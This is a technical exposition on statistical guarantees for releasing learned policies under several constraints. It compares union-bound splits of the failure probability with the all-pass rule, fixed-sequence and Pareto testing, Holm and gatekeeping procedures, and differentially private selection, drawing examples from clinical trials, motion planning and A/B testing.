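The split that would be best if the margins were known does slightly worse than the equal split when the algorithm has to estimate which margin is wider. A milder split does negligibly better. An unequal split helps much more when the margins are far apart. If the wider margin were 8 standard errors, the algorithm would get the order wrong only 3% of the time, and both claims would pass with probability 0.78 under shares of 0.045 and 0.005, compared with 0.71 under the equal split.

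The candidate may also overfit the learning data, so it makes sense to subtract something from each estimated margin before computing the shares and to give every claim a minimum share.

### Weighted Bonferroni procedures

Statisticians have studied unequal splits as weighted Bonferroni procedures, which *Optimal P-value Weighting with Independent Information* (2017) traces back to Spjøtvoll in 1972 and Holm in 1979. Each of m hypotheses has a nonnegative weight w_i, and the weights average 1. The test of hypothesis i succeeds if its p-value is at most w_i δ/m, which is claim i's share of δ.

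Wasserman and Roeder derive the weights that maximise average power, meaning the expected proportion of hypotheses that are truly nonzero effects and pass their tests. If ξ_i is the true effect in standard errors, the best share is

δ_i = 1 − Φ( ξ_i/2 + c/ξ_i ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and c is a constant that makes the shares sum to δ. Very strong effects get small shares because, as *Improving power in genome-wide association studies* points out, they are likely to pass whatever their weight. Very weak effects also get small shares, since they would probably fail anyway. The largest shares go to effects of middling strength.

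This formula does not suit policy release. A geneticist testing thousands of markers can abandon those unlikely to pass, but an operator who abandons one claim cannot release the policy. Other criteria can also lead to claims being abandoned. In their replication study, Robertson and Jaki use a first clinical trial to set the weights for a second, maximising the chance that at least one test succeeds. In one analysis of an eye-drop treatment, four comparisons received weights of 0.53, 0.47, 0 and 0, so the last two could not pass. The right criterion for a release is the probability that every test succeeds, which statisticians call conjunctive power. Robertson and Jaki credit Xi and Chen with a numerical method for maximising it, for both independent and correlated estimates.

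The reported gains come mostly from calculations and simulations of other criteria. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) considers a model in which some effects are large and the rest are zero. When fewer than 40% are large, the best weights raise power by at least 50% over the equal split for most of the effect sizes considered, and by three to four times in the best cases. But in the eye-drop trials, the weights did not change which hypotheses passed both trials in any of the six analyses.

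Wasserman and Roeder also find that wrong weights usually do little harm, but this depends on having many hypotheses. With 1,000 tests that each have a 50% chance of success under the equal split, giving one test ten times the share of every other test raises its chance to 72% and lowers the others' only to 49.9%. With five such tests, the same ratio raises the favored test's chance to 70% but lowers each of the other four's to 36%. Since all five must pass, a wrong choice does far more harm here than in genetics.

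### Risk allocation in control

Engineers who plan vehicle movements face a problem closer to policy release. A chance constraint limits the probability that a vehicle hits an obstacle or leaves a permitted region, and a joint chance constraint limits that probability over the whole mission. According to *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), in 1999 Prékopa became the first to use the union bound to split a joint constraint into separate ones. In *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) then treated dividing the allowed failure probability among those constraints as a resource allocation problem. They compare it to a racing driver who stays well away from the wall on the straight, where going closer saves no time, and cuts close to it at the corner.

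Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, starts from the equal split and repeats four steps:

1. Find the best plan under the current shares. A smaller share means a wider safety margin around that obstacle.
2. Identify the active constraints, those whose safety margin the plan touches. Every other constraint has an actual risk below its share.
3. Move the share of each inactive constraint part of the way down to its actual risk.
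4. Divide the freed risk equally among the active constraints.

The plan never gets worse, because step 3 leaves the current plan allowed and step 4 only adds options. The algorithm stops when the objective no longer improves noticeably, or when all or none of the constraints are active. In a second paper, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem for linear systems with normal noise, a convex objective and a total risk of at most 0.5. Their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best shares, but in simulations it usually matched or beat a slower standard method.

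Ono and Williams tested the first version on an underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the seabed, with a collision probability of at most 0.05. The vehicle's average altitude was 55.2, compared with 99.3 under an older method, ellipsoidal relaxation. This difference does not measure the gain over the equal split, because ellipsoidal relaxation spreads risk uniformly but also uses a much looser bound. Its plan had an actual collision probability below 0.00001.

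Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) compare the two splits directly in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*. They simulated a spacecraft that had to approach another while staying within a line-of-sight region, with a total failure probability of at most 0.03 over 15 time steps. The actual failure probability was 0.0123 with equal shares and 0.02998 with iterative risk allocation. The equal split left more than half of the permitted risk unused, but using it reduced the objective, a weighted sum of deviations and control effort, only slightly, so unused risk is a poor measure of how much a better split would help.

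Even the best split is conservative when failures can coincide, because the union bound allows for the case where they never do. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), which concerns power grids, makes this criticism of both equal and optimised shares. Research on allocation continues. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) adapts the iterative algorithm to controllers built from data, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) allocates risk while the controller runs.

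Offline policy improvement could use the same loop during learning. The algorithm would find the best policy that it predicts will pass under the current shares, move failure probability from the claims with slack to the claims that limit the policy, and search again. This could improve both the candidate and its chance of release. However, an offline algorithm has to estimate each constraint's actual risk from the learning data, with the errors described above, whereas control engineers can compute it from a known noise distribution.

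The offline methods described so far do not optimise the split. Satija and colleagues use the equal split. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose each δ_i, so the levels can reflect severity but do not respond to the margins.

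## When δ need not be divided

An operator who only has to decide whether to release one candidate policy can test every claim at the full δ, however many claims there are. A bad release happens only if the candidate passes every test, including the test of a false claim, and it passes that test with probability at most δ. The union bound limits the probability that any of the bounds is wrong, which is a stronger guarantee than the operator needs.

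### The proof

Under the all-pass rule, the algorithm fixes one candidate before it uses the safety data, tests each of the k claims at level δ, and releases the candidate only if all k tests succeed. Let A_i be the event that the i-th test succeeds. A test at level δ passes a false claim with probability at most δ, so Pr(A_i) ≤ δ whenever the i-th claim is false.

If every claim is true, no release can be bad. Otherwise, pick any false claim and call it claim j. A release needs every test to succeed, including the j-th, so

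Pr(release) = Pr(A₁ and A₂ and … and A_k) ≤ Pr(A_j) ≤ δ.

The release guarantee therefore holds for any number of claims and any dependence between their estimates. Each extra claim adds a test that can block the release but can't make a bad candidate more likely to be released.

The learning data determine the candidate, and therefore which of its claims are false. The guarantee still holds because both are fixed before the algorithm uses the safety data. For every possible set of learning data, the probability of a bad release is at most δ, so the overall probability is also at most δ.

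The levels may also differ between claims. If the algorithm tests claim i at level δ_i, the probability of a bad release is at most the largest δ_i. The first section described an algorithm with five constraints, each with a failure probability of 0.05, that released a bad policy on 25 datasets in 100. An algorithm that keeps its safety data separate and follows the all-pass rule would release a bad policy with probability at most 0.05.

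In the running example, the critical value falls from 2.326 to 1.645, so the amount subtracted from each average falls from 0.074 to 0.052. A candidate with two average margins of 0.06 would fail under any split of δ, but under the all-pass rule both claims pass with lower bounds of 0.008.

In terms of p-values, the equal split passes a candidate if its largest p-value is at most δ/k, and some unequal split passes it if the p-values sum to at most δ. The all-pass rule only requires the largest p-value to be at most δ. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) adjust the settings of a trained prediction model until its error rates meet limits chosen by the user. They prove the all-pass rule valid by showing that the largest of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that at least one limit is broken. They use the rule for an object detector that must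 meet three limits at once.

### Acceptance sampling

The usual source for the rule is a paper on quality control, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; journal version 1982). It considers a buyer of upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger thought the test too simple to be new but had found it described only in a 1978 paper by Tsutakawa and Hewett, which used it to compare two regression lines.

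It was attractive in practice because the buyer did not have to model the nine measurements jointly. Some are counts, others are continuous, and several are probably correlated, but the proof requires only a valid test for each one. An operator releasing a policy could likewise use a t-test for the reward claim and a concentration inequality for a cost with rare, large weights, and the proof would not change.

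Berger also showed that the guarantee is usually tight. The probability of accepting bad fabric comes closest to α when one property just misses its standard and the others are excellent. The excellent properties almost always pass, so the fabric is accepted almost whenever the remaining test errs, which happens with probability α. In the running example, suppose one margin is just below zero, the other four are 0.12, and the estimates are independent. Each of the four true claims passes with probability 0.984, so the algorithm releases the candidate with probability 0.05 × 0.984⁴, or about 0.047.

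### Co-primary endpoints

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same reasoning to clinical trials. Its guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), calls outcomes co-primary endpoints when a drug must show an effect on all of them to count as effective. A migraine drug, for example, may have to increase both the share of patients without pain after two hours and the share without their most bothersome other symptom. Each endpoint can be tested at the full significance level because the trial can succeed in only one way. Requiring an effect on every endpoint raises the chance of missing an effective drug, so the FDA recommends a larger trial.

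Some statisticians have suggested making up for this by testing each co-primary endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05. The FDA rejects the idea because it weakens the evidence on each aspect of the disease. It also makes it easier for a drug that works on only one endpoint to be approved. In Berger's worst case, a drug relieves pain very well but does nothing for the other symptom. It will nearly always pass the pain test, so its chance of approval is close to the error rate of the other test, and raising that test's level raises the chance of approval by about as much.

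Another way to avoid dividing α is to combine the outcomes into one measure, such as the time to the first heart attack, stroke or death, and test only that. This certifies less because a drug can improve the combined measure while making its most serious component worse, as the FDA warns. Satija and colleagues make the same objection to a single constraint on a weighted sum of rewards, since a large gain on one signal can hide a loss on another.

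### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

Technology companies compare versions of a product by showing each to a random group of users. A new version may have to improve a success metric, such as minutes of music played, without lowering a guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, by more than a set tolerance. The guardrail works like a cost limit. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules used at Spotify. It argues that standard corrections such as Bonferroni's control the error of the rule that ships a change if any metric improves, and are typically wrong for other decision rules.

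Under their own basic rule, a change ships if at least one of S success metrics improves significantly and every guardrail passes. They test each guardrail at the full α and each success metric at α/S, because each success metric is another chance to ship a useless change. With five metrics of each type and α = 0.05, the levels are 0.01 for success metrics and 0.05 for guardrails. Dividing α by the total number of metrics would put all ten at 0.005.

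The same mixture works when an operator has several measures of reward. Suppose a gain on any one of three rewards would justify a new policy, as long as the policy also meets the four cost limits. The algorithm tests each reward at 0.05/3, with a critical value of 2.128, and each cost at 0.05. If the policy must instead do at least as well as the baseline on all three rewards, all seven tests can use 0.05.

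Schultzberg and colleagues' lemma for guardrails assumes that every guardrail test passes with probability α whenever any guardrail metric fails its standard, but tests of metrics that meet their standards will pass more often than that. The conclusion still holds without this assumption, because Berger's proof uses only the test of one failing metric.

Spotify's full rule adds checks that can only stop a launch, so they cannot increase the probability of shipping a bad change. One tests for significant harm to any metric, including the share of users whose app crashes, and another tests for signs that the experiment itself went wrong. An operator can likewise refuse to release a policy that has passed every test, for instance because a few episodes carry most of the weight or because a clinician objects. The release guarantee still holds even if these vetoes are based on the safety data.

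### The division in multi-objective HCPI

Multi-objective HCPI tests each of d reward signals at δ/d. Satija and colleagues give a valid union-bound proof, but for one fixed candidate the method is stricter than the proof shows. A candidate that falls short on some signal passes that signal's test with probability at most δ/d, so the algorithm returns it with at most that probability. This bound is 0.05 in their main experiments, which use two signals and δ = 0.1, and 0.01 in the running example, which has five claims and δ = 0.05.

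Testing at the full δ would help most on small datasets. With ten safety episodes, five claims and δ = 0.05, it lowers Student's critical value from 2.821 to 1.833. It also reduces the error from skewed estimates. In the earlier example with a skewness of −2, the all-pass rule limits bad releases to 5.7%, whereas the five failure probabilities under the equal split sum to 6.7%.

Two details of the method would have to change first. One is that each test compares the candidate with μ_i, the baseline's average return in the log. If that average includes safety episodes, the claim being tested varies with the safety data. The same candidate may fall short of μ₁ on some datasets and of μ₂ on others, so the proof has no fixed false claim to build on. Estimating the difference between the two policies, as the running example does, avoids this problem.

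The other detail is that the search tests up to ten candidate mixtures on the same safety data. If all ten are bad, each can pass with probability up to δ/d, and with two signals these probabilities can total 5δ. The search therefore requires dividing δ by the number of candidates, regardless of the number of signals.

### Shares chosen after the data

Choosing the shares of δ after looking at the safety data invalidates simultaneous bounds, as the previous section showed, but release decisions based on those shares are still sound. Suppose claim j is false and its share δ_j was chosen from the data in any way. A release requires the p-value of claim j to be at most δ_j, and therefore at most δ, since δ_j never exceeds δ. Because claim j is false, its p-value is at most δ with probability at most δ.

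Searching for a good split is therefore harmless for a release decision, but unnecessary. If a candidate passes under some split, all its p-values are at most δ, so it also passes when every claim is tested at the full δ.

Severity can still justify a smaller level. The operator might test the claim about dangerously low blood sugar at 0.002 and the other four at 0.05. A policy that breaks the blood-sugar limit is then accepted with probability at most 0.002. Under the union bound, the other levels would have to add up to at most 0.048. Here the sum is not restricted, so the operator can set a strict level for one harm regardless of the levels used for the other claims. A claim about a severe harm may still fail if the policy is close to the limit, because the test for that claim is strict.

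### Promises that still need a division

The proof limits the probability of releasing a bad candidate, which is a weaker guarantee than having all the bounds hold simultaneously. If each of the five lower bounds in the running example has a failure probability of 0.05, the probability that at least one is wrong can reach 0.25, as with the five constraints in the first section. The operator may release the policy based on these bounds but may not claim with 95% confidence that all five are correct.

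A single lower bound that holds for every margin can be obtained without dividing δ. Suppose claim j has the smallest true margin. Its lower bound L_j is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and the smallest reported bound is no larger than L_j. The smallest reported bound is therefore below every true margin with probability at least 1 − δ. If the five bounds are 0.031, 0.012, 0.044, 0.020 and 0.058, the operator can certify that every margin is at least 0.012. Certifying all five margins at their individual bounds simultaneously would require wider bounds. The common bound is most useful when the margins are on comparable scales.

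δ must also be divided when a certificate lists only the claims that passed. Suppose a candidate fails one of five tests, and the operator keeps the baseline but publishes the four claims that passed as established. Each false claim has its own chance of being listed. If all five claims are barely false and independent, at least one passes on 23% of datasets, whereas the all-pass rule almost never releases such a candidate. The FDA takes the same approach to drugs that can succeed in several ways. A burn treatment, for example, might qualify either by closing wounds faster or by reducing scars. If each endpoint has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a benefit, an ineffective drug succeeds on at least one endpoint about 5% of the time with two independent endpoints, 7% with three, and 22% with ten.

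The same problem arises when an algorithm tests several candidates. The all-pass rule limits the chance that a given bad candidate passes, but an algorithm that tests ten bad candidates has ten chances to accept one. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore take the largest p-value among each candidate's claims, then apply a multiple-testing correction across the candidates.

### A guarantee for the dataset in hand

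The all-pass argument does not apply to the Bayesian goal of Satija and colleagues. They want the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every signal, up to a small tolerance, with probability greater than 1 − δ given the operator's one dataset.

Suppose 100 environments are equally plausible given the data. The first claim is false in four of them, the second is false in four others, and so on for all five claims. Each claim is false with probability 0.04, but some claim is false in 20 of the 100 environments, so the policy is bad with probability 0.20. The proof for the all-pass rule relies on one claim staying false while the safety data vary. Here, which claim is false depends on the environment, so the separate probabilities can add up.

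Given the same data, one kind of guarantee can allow a release that the other does not. In the running example, suppose all five averages equal 0.052, just enough to pass at the full δ. The all-pass rule then releases the policy. With a flat prior and independent errors, however, each margin is negative with posterior probability 0.05, so the policy breaks at least one claim with posterior probability 0.226. The all-pass rule still limits the probability of a bad release to δ in every environment, and therefore also when the environment is drawn from a proper prior. That probability is an average over all datasets, including the many on which the algorithm keeps the baseline, so it can be low even when the probability given a particular dataset is high.

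A policy meets the Bayesian goal if the posterior probabilities of its separate failures sum to at most δ. With a flat prior and normal estimates, these probabilities equal the p-values, so the condition is the same as the one for a successful unequal split. The operator may look at the data before choosing the shares because the posterior already conditions on the data. Drawing many environments from the posterior and counting how often every claim holds is more accurate, because it accounts for failures that occur together, and it does not require dividing δ.

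However, this goal does not justify using δ/d in multi-objective HCPI. As Satija and colleagues note, HCPI provides frequentist bounds, which limit how often errors occur over repeated datasets. Without a prior, dividing δ among these bounds does not produce a posterior probability.

### How conservative the rule remains

The all-pass rule can be far stricter than a failure probability of δ requires. Suppose k independent claims all have margins of zero. Each test passes with probability δ, so the algorithm releases the candidate with probability δ^k. For the running example this is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, and margins slightly below zero would give almost the same figure. Positive correlation raises the probability to about 0.0016 if every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.05 if the correlation is perfect. The rule also tends to reject good policies whose margins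 are all positive but small, since such a policy has only a small chance of passing each test and must pass them all.

No sensible rule can lower the critical value when several claims are close to their limits, because it would break the guarantee in Berger's worst case. A sensible rule is monotone, meaning that if it releases a candidate, it would also release any other whose averages are all at least as high. Suppose a monotone rule releases a candidate whose first average is only 1.5 standard errors above zero. It must then release any candidate whose first average is at least that high and whose other averages are higher still. If the first margin is just below zero and the others are enormous, such averages occur with probability 0.067, which exceeds the allowed 0.05. Under the normal approximation with known standard errors, the all-pass rule therefore releases good candidates at least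 as often as any other monotone rule with the same guarantee. Berger takes the general theorem from a 1952 paper by Lehmann.

Rules that are not monotone can do better. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs a test for normal data with a known covariance matrix. The test has the same maximum error rate as the likelihood ratio test, which in this problem is the all-pass rule with the undivided critical value, and it always has a higher chance of detecting that every claim is true. But by Lehmann's theorem, it must sometimes release one candidate and reject another whose averages are all at least as high. An operator would find this hard to defend to a hospital or a regulator.

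### Levels for each guarantee

The table gives a sufficient level for each of the k claims. The critical values are for the running example, with five claims and δ = 0.05 unless a row gives different values.

| Guarantee | Level for each claim | Critical value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release guarantee for one fixed candidate | δ | 1.645 |
| The same, with a separate limit δ_i on each kind of failure | δ_i, with no restriction on the sum | 2.878 at 0.002, 1.645 at 0.05 |
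| The same, where a gain on any one of S rewards is enough | δ/S for rewards, δ for costs | 2.128 for three rewards, 1.645 for costs |
| One lower bound that holds for every margin | δ | 1.645 |
| A separate lower bound on each margin, all correct together | δ/k, or shares fixed in advance that sum to δ | 2.326 |
| A list of passed claims that contains no false one | δ/k, or shares fixed in advance that sum to δ | 2.326 |
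| Release guarantee for N candidates tested on the same safety data | δ/N | 2.576 for ten candidates |
| Posterior probability of at most δ that any claim is false | Posterior failure probabilities that sum to at most δ | 2.326 if all are equal and the prior is flat |

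## Several candidate policies and partial certificates

Under the all-pass rule, testing more candidates raises the chance of a bad release, although adding claims does not. Suppose ten candidates are tested on the same safety data, each with one margin just below zero and four far above zero, and every test uses the 0.05 level. If the candidates' estimates are independent, at least one candidate passes all five tests on 40% of datasets. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, the figure is still about 12%.

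### The ten mixtures in multi-objective HCPI

Satija and colleagues run a search of this kind. Their method learns a policy π_t from the learning data and forms ten candidates by mixing it with the baseline π_b:

π = (1 − α)π_t + απ_b, for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9.

It tests all ten on the same safety data and returns the best of those that pass, although the proof covers only one fixed policy. The general formulation searches over all policies for one whose bounds on the safety data are high enough. The suggested optimiser for small problems is CMA-ES, which tries many policies in turn. Each trial is another test on the safety data.

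Cautious mixtures of π_t and the baseline have much steadier estimates than π_t, so they may pass where π_t fails. In the first section, an episode with twenty decisions and a ratio of 1.2 at each had a weight of about 38. An equal mixture with the baseline lowers each ratio to 1.1 and the weight to 6.7.

The union bound allows for a tenfold increase in the error, but the mixtures are so alike that the true increase is probably much smaller. With one decision per episode, there may be no increase at all. A mixture then has the weight (1 − α)w + α, so its per-episode estimate for the reward claim is

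[(1 − α)w + α]R − R = (1 − α)(wR − R).

Each mixture's average and standard error are those of π_t multiplied by 1 − α, so the ten mixtures pass or fail this claim together under the t-test. Their true margins also have the same sign, so ten tests of the claim carry no more risk than one. This also holds for long episodes if the operator draws one of the two policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

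Satija and colleagues mix the policies at every decision and estimate the candidate's return itself rather than its difference from the baseline's return, so their ten tests can give different results.

### One p-value for each candidate

Angelopoulos and colleagues give each candidate a single p-value, the largest over its claims, and correct for multiple testing only across candidates. The simplest correction passes a candidate if its p-value is at most δ/N. The proof uses only the p-values, so it works for policies as well as for the model settings they study.

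Ten candidates with five claims each make 50 tests. Dividing δ by 50 would give each test a level of 0.001 and a critical value of 3.090. Dividing δ by ten instead raises the level to 0.005 and lowers the critical value to 2.576, so reaching the same confidence width requires 30% fewer episodes.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes satisfies all its claims, whether or not it is released. The operator can therefore choose among the passing candidates by any criterion, including their estimated rewards on the same safety data. The guarantee still holds for a policy chosen for its high estimated reward, but that estimate will be too high on average.

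Whether extra candidates are worth testing depends on how much they differ. Suppose each candidate has one doubtful claim, with a true margin of 2.5 standard errors. One candidate tested alone passes with probability 0.80. If the operator tests ten near-copies at δ/10 each, the probability that at least one passes falls to about 0.47, because they nearly always pass or fail together. With ten independent estimates, that probability rises to 0.998. Candidates that share safety data and differ only slightly, like the ten mixtures, are closer to copies.

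Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried a uniform concentration inequality, which bounds the error rate of every setting at once. It consistently did worse than dividing δ by N, partly because deriving such an inequality also involves a union bound over a large grid.

### Testing candidates in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The operator lists them in an order that does not depend on the safety data, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can pass a bad candidate only if it passes the earliest bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ.

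The ten mixtures have a natural order, from the most cautious to the boldest. Suppose that episodes in the running example have a single decision, and that π_t has an average reward margin of 0.10 but an average margin of −0.02 on one cost. The baseline's average margin on that cost is 0.10, and the other three costs pass easily. A mixture's average margin on the difficult cost is then

(1 − α)(−0.02) + α(0.10).

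Its standard error depends on how the baseline's own cost varies. The table assumes that this cost has a standard deviation of 0.2 across episodes and a correlation of 0.5 with the weighted cost.

| Baseline's share α | Average cost margin | Subtracted in a fixed order (level δ) | Subtracted after dividing by ten (level δ/10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
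| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

If the operator tests the mixtures in a fixed order, those from α = 0.9 down to 0.5 pass, and the operator can release the one at α = 0.5, which has an estimated reward gain of 0.05. If the operator instead divides δ by ten, the mixtures pass only down to α = 0.6, where the estimated gain is 0.04.

When policies are tested in a fixed order, the first failure ends the procedure. With the ten independent candidates above, none can pass unless the first one does, so the probability that at least one passes is 0.80 instead of 0.998. Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this risk by starting at several points on the list and giving each start an equal share of δ. Two starts, each at 0.025, raise the probability to 0.91.

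One comparison of these corrections used a model that predicts household medical spending and can withhold predictions when uncertainty is high. The model withheld predictions less often with fixed-sequence testing than with the more conservative methods, by a little over five percentage points.

### Pareto Testing

Many sets of candidates have no natural order, especially when several limits apply. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, learn an order from part of the data. Their users want to choose settings for a trained model so that some quantities stay within limits and others, the free quantities, are as low as possible. The method has five steps:

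1. Split the data kept back from training into an optimisation part and a testing part.
2. Estimate every quantity for every setting on the optimisation part. Keep only the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on all quantities.
3. Compute each remaining setting's p-value on the optimisation part, again taking the largest over the limits. Sort the settings from the smallest p-value to the largest.
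4. Test the settings in that order on the testing part, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.
5. Return the passing setting with the lowest free quantity. With several free quantities, return the passing settings that make the best trade-offs.

The guarantee follows from fixed-sequence testing, because the order is fixed before the testing part of the data is used. The user may also choose at random among the returned settings, since the average of values within a limit is also within it. The same is true of certified policies if the operator draws one at random for each episode.

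Discarding some settings can help even when a fixed order tests every setting at the full δ, because each extra setting is another chance to fail before the procedure reaches the useful ones. An earlier method from Angelopoulos and colleagues sorts all settings by their estimated p-values, so many settings with similar accuracy but high running costs may come before those that cost less to run.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base, a twelve-layer language model, fine-tuned for five text-classification tasks. Three thresholds controlled how much computation to skip by dropping words from the input, stopping at an early layer or removing attention heads. The grid had 20, 18 and 18 values for the three thresholds, which gave 6,480 settings. They aimed to minimise computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit, with δ = 0.1.

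Across 50 to 100 random splits of the data, Pareto Testing used the least computation on average of the valid methods on all five tasks and at every limit tried. The valid methods all broke the limit less than 10% of the time, while methods that did not account for the number of settings exceeded that rate.

In another experiment, on a task with three classes, they limited both the average loss of accuracy and the loss in the worst class. When the average limit was strict, it determined which settings passed, but as they relaxed it, the worst-class limit became the deciding one. Pareto Testing again saved more computation than the alternatives. They also replaced the full grid with a standard optimiser, and as few as 50 evaluations gave reasonable results.

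For policy improvement, the learning data can serve as the optimisation part. The reward must be at least the baseline's and should also be as high as possible. With only 250 learning episodes, the order of the candidates would be rough, and policies trained on those episodes would look better on them than they really are. Neither problem affects the guarantee, but either could put a poor candidate early in the list.

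*Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) uses Pareto Testing to choose settings for a system that locates several sound sources. It finds the frontier by grid search or Bayesian optimisation and keeps the same testing procedure.

### Certificates that list separate claims

The methods above pass or reject a candidate as a whole. An operator may want a certificate that lists individual claims, for example to show the developers of a rejected policy which limits it meets. As shown earlier, testing each of five claims at 0.01 keeps the probability of listing any false claim to at most δ. Other procedures with the same guarantee can list more claims because they reassign a passing claim's share of δ to the others.

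Angelopoulos and colleagues use a general version of this idea, which Bretz, Maurer, Brannath and Posch developed for clinical trials. Each claim starts with a share of δ and passes if its p-value is at most its share. When a claim passes, the procedure divides its share among the claims that have not yet passed, in proportions fixed in advance, and continues until no remaining claim can pass.

Reassigning the shares of claims that have passed is safe because, until a false claim passes, only true claims' shares have been reassigned. The false claims' shares are largest when every true claim has passed, and even then they total at most δ. The union bound therefore limits the probability that any false claim passes to δ, however the estimates depend on each other.

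Suppose the candidate's reward claim has a p-value of 0.028, and its four cost claims have p-values of 0.004, 0.021, 0.200 and 0.012. The all-pass rule rejects the candidate because of the third cost claim, but some of the other claims may still be worth certifying.

**Holm's procedure** starts with equal shares and divides each passed claim's share equally among the remaining claims. Cost 1 passes at level 0.01, so the other four claims each gain 0.0025 and their levels rise to 0.0125. Cost 4 then passes, and dividing its share among the last three claims raises their levels to 0.0167. The smallest remaining p-value, 0.021, is above that level, so the procedure stops with two claims on the list. The equal split would have listed only cost 1.

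**A fixed order** tests the claims one at a time, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the operator chose the order cost 1, cost 2, reward, cost 3, cost 4. The first three pass at 0.05 and cost 3 fails, so cost 4 is never tested despite its low p-value. If cost 3 had come first, the list would have been empty.

**Gatekeeping** arranges the claims in groups and gives a later group a share of the failure probability only after every claim in the earlier group has passed. Suppose costs 1 and 2 concern serious harms and form the gate, each starting with 0.025. Cost 1 passes, so its share moves to cost 2, which passes at 0.05. The full 0.05 then moves to the reward claim, which also passes, and is then split equally between costs 3 and 4. Cost 4 passes at 0.025, so its share moves to cost 3, which fails at 0.05.

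| Claim | p-value | Equal split | Holm | Fixed order | Gatekeeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost 1 | 0.004 | 0.01, passes | 0.01, passes | 0.05, passes | 0.025, passes |
| Cost 2 | 0.021 | 0.01, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.05, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Reward | 0.028 | 0.01, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.05, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Cost 3 | 0.200 | 0.01, fails | 0.0167, fails | 0.05, fails | 0.05, fails |
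| Cost 4 | 0.012 | 0.01, fails | 0.0125, passes | no test | 0.025, passes |

Gatekeeping lists the most claims here, but if cost 2 had failed, it would not have tested the reward claim or cost 4 and would have listed fewer claims than Holm's procedure. The operator may want this restriction, because the certificate then lists a gain in reward only for a policy that has passed the tests for serious harm. Holm's procedure is safer when the operator is unsure which claims matter most or are most likely to pass. It always lists at least as many claims as the equal split.

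The claims on these lists come without useful numerical bounds. Holm's procedure certifies that the margin on cost 4 is at least zero, but the equal split gives a simultaneous lower bound of −0.002 on that margin.

The operator should also decide before seeing the safety data whether the certificate will be all-or-nothing or a list. Suppose the operator releases the policy if all five claims pass at 0.05, and otherwise publishes Holm's list. Each method alone makes a false statement with probability at most 0.05, but these errors may occur on different datasets. If all five claims are false, the probability of a false statement from the combined procedure can reach 0.09 under the worst dependence among the tests.

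Shares of δ can pass between candidates in the same way as between claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to an image classifier with two settings and two error limits. They tested about a million pairs of settings, with most of δ passing from safe pairs to nearby riskier ones. With δ = 0.1, the chosen pair exceeded a limit on about 10% of data splits, so the correction left almost none of δ unused.

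### Noisy selection in SNPL

Learning an order from data requires setting some data aside. SNPL, a method by Cho and colleagues, avoids this by adding random noise to the selection and lowering the significance level of the tests, which lets it learn and certify on the whole dataset.

The noise makes the selection ε-stable. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one observation, a is the selection algorithm and E is any set of possible selections, then

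Pr( a(D) ∈ E ) ≤ e^ε Pr( a(D′) ∈ E ).

The probability here is over the added noise alone. The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person. When ε is small, no single observation has much influence on which policies the algorithm selects.

Stability also limits how much harm the reuse can do. Suppose a bound would be wrong with probability q if the selection had used a separate copy of the data. When both steps use the same n observations, the probability is at most e^I q + β, where

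I = nε²/2 + ε √( n ln(2/β) / 2 )

and β is any number between 0 and δ. To keep the total at δ, the algorithm must therefore compute its bounds at the lower level

δ′ = (δ − β) e^(−I).

Setting ε = γ/√n for a constant γ makes I independent of n. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the best choice of β gives δ′ of about 0.081, a modest reduction. Cho and colleagues recommend values of γ up to 0.5 and say that those below 0.5 keep at least roughly half of the original level. But at γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives δ′ of about 0.035, or 35% of the original.

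The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a threshold from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with scale 2Bη/ε. Here η is the largest number of policies to select, and B limits how far one observation can move a policy's smallest lower bound.
2. Go through the policies one at a time. For each, compute a lower bound on every protected margin at level δ′ and take the smallest.
3. Add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4Bη/ε to that smallest bound, and select the policy if the result exceeds the threshold. Stop after η selections or at the end of the list.
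4. Recompute the bounds without noise, so that they hold jointly for all selected policies and all protected outcomes.
5. Among the selected policies whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal outcome. If there is none, keep the baseline.

The gain comes from step 4, which corrects for at most η policies instead of the whole list. The finite-sample version uses an empirical Bernstein bound with a union bound. The large-sample version uses a critical value that accounts for the correlations among the estimates.

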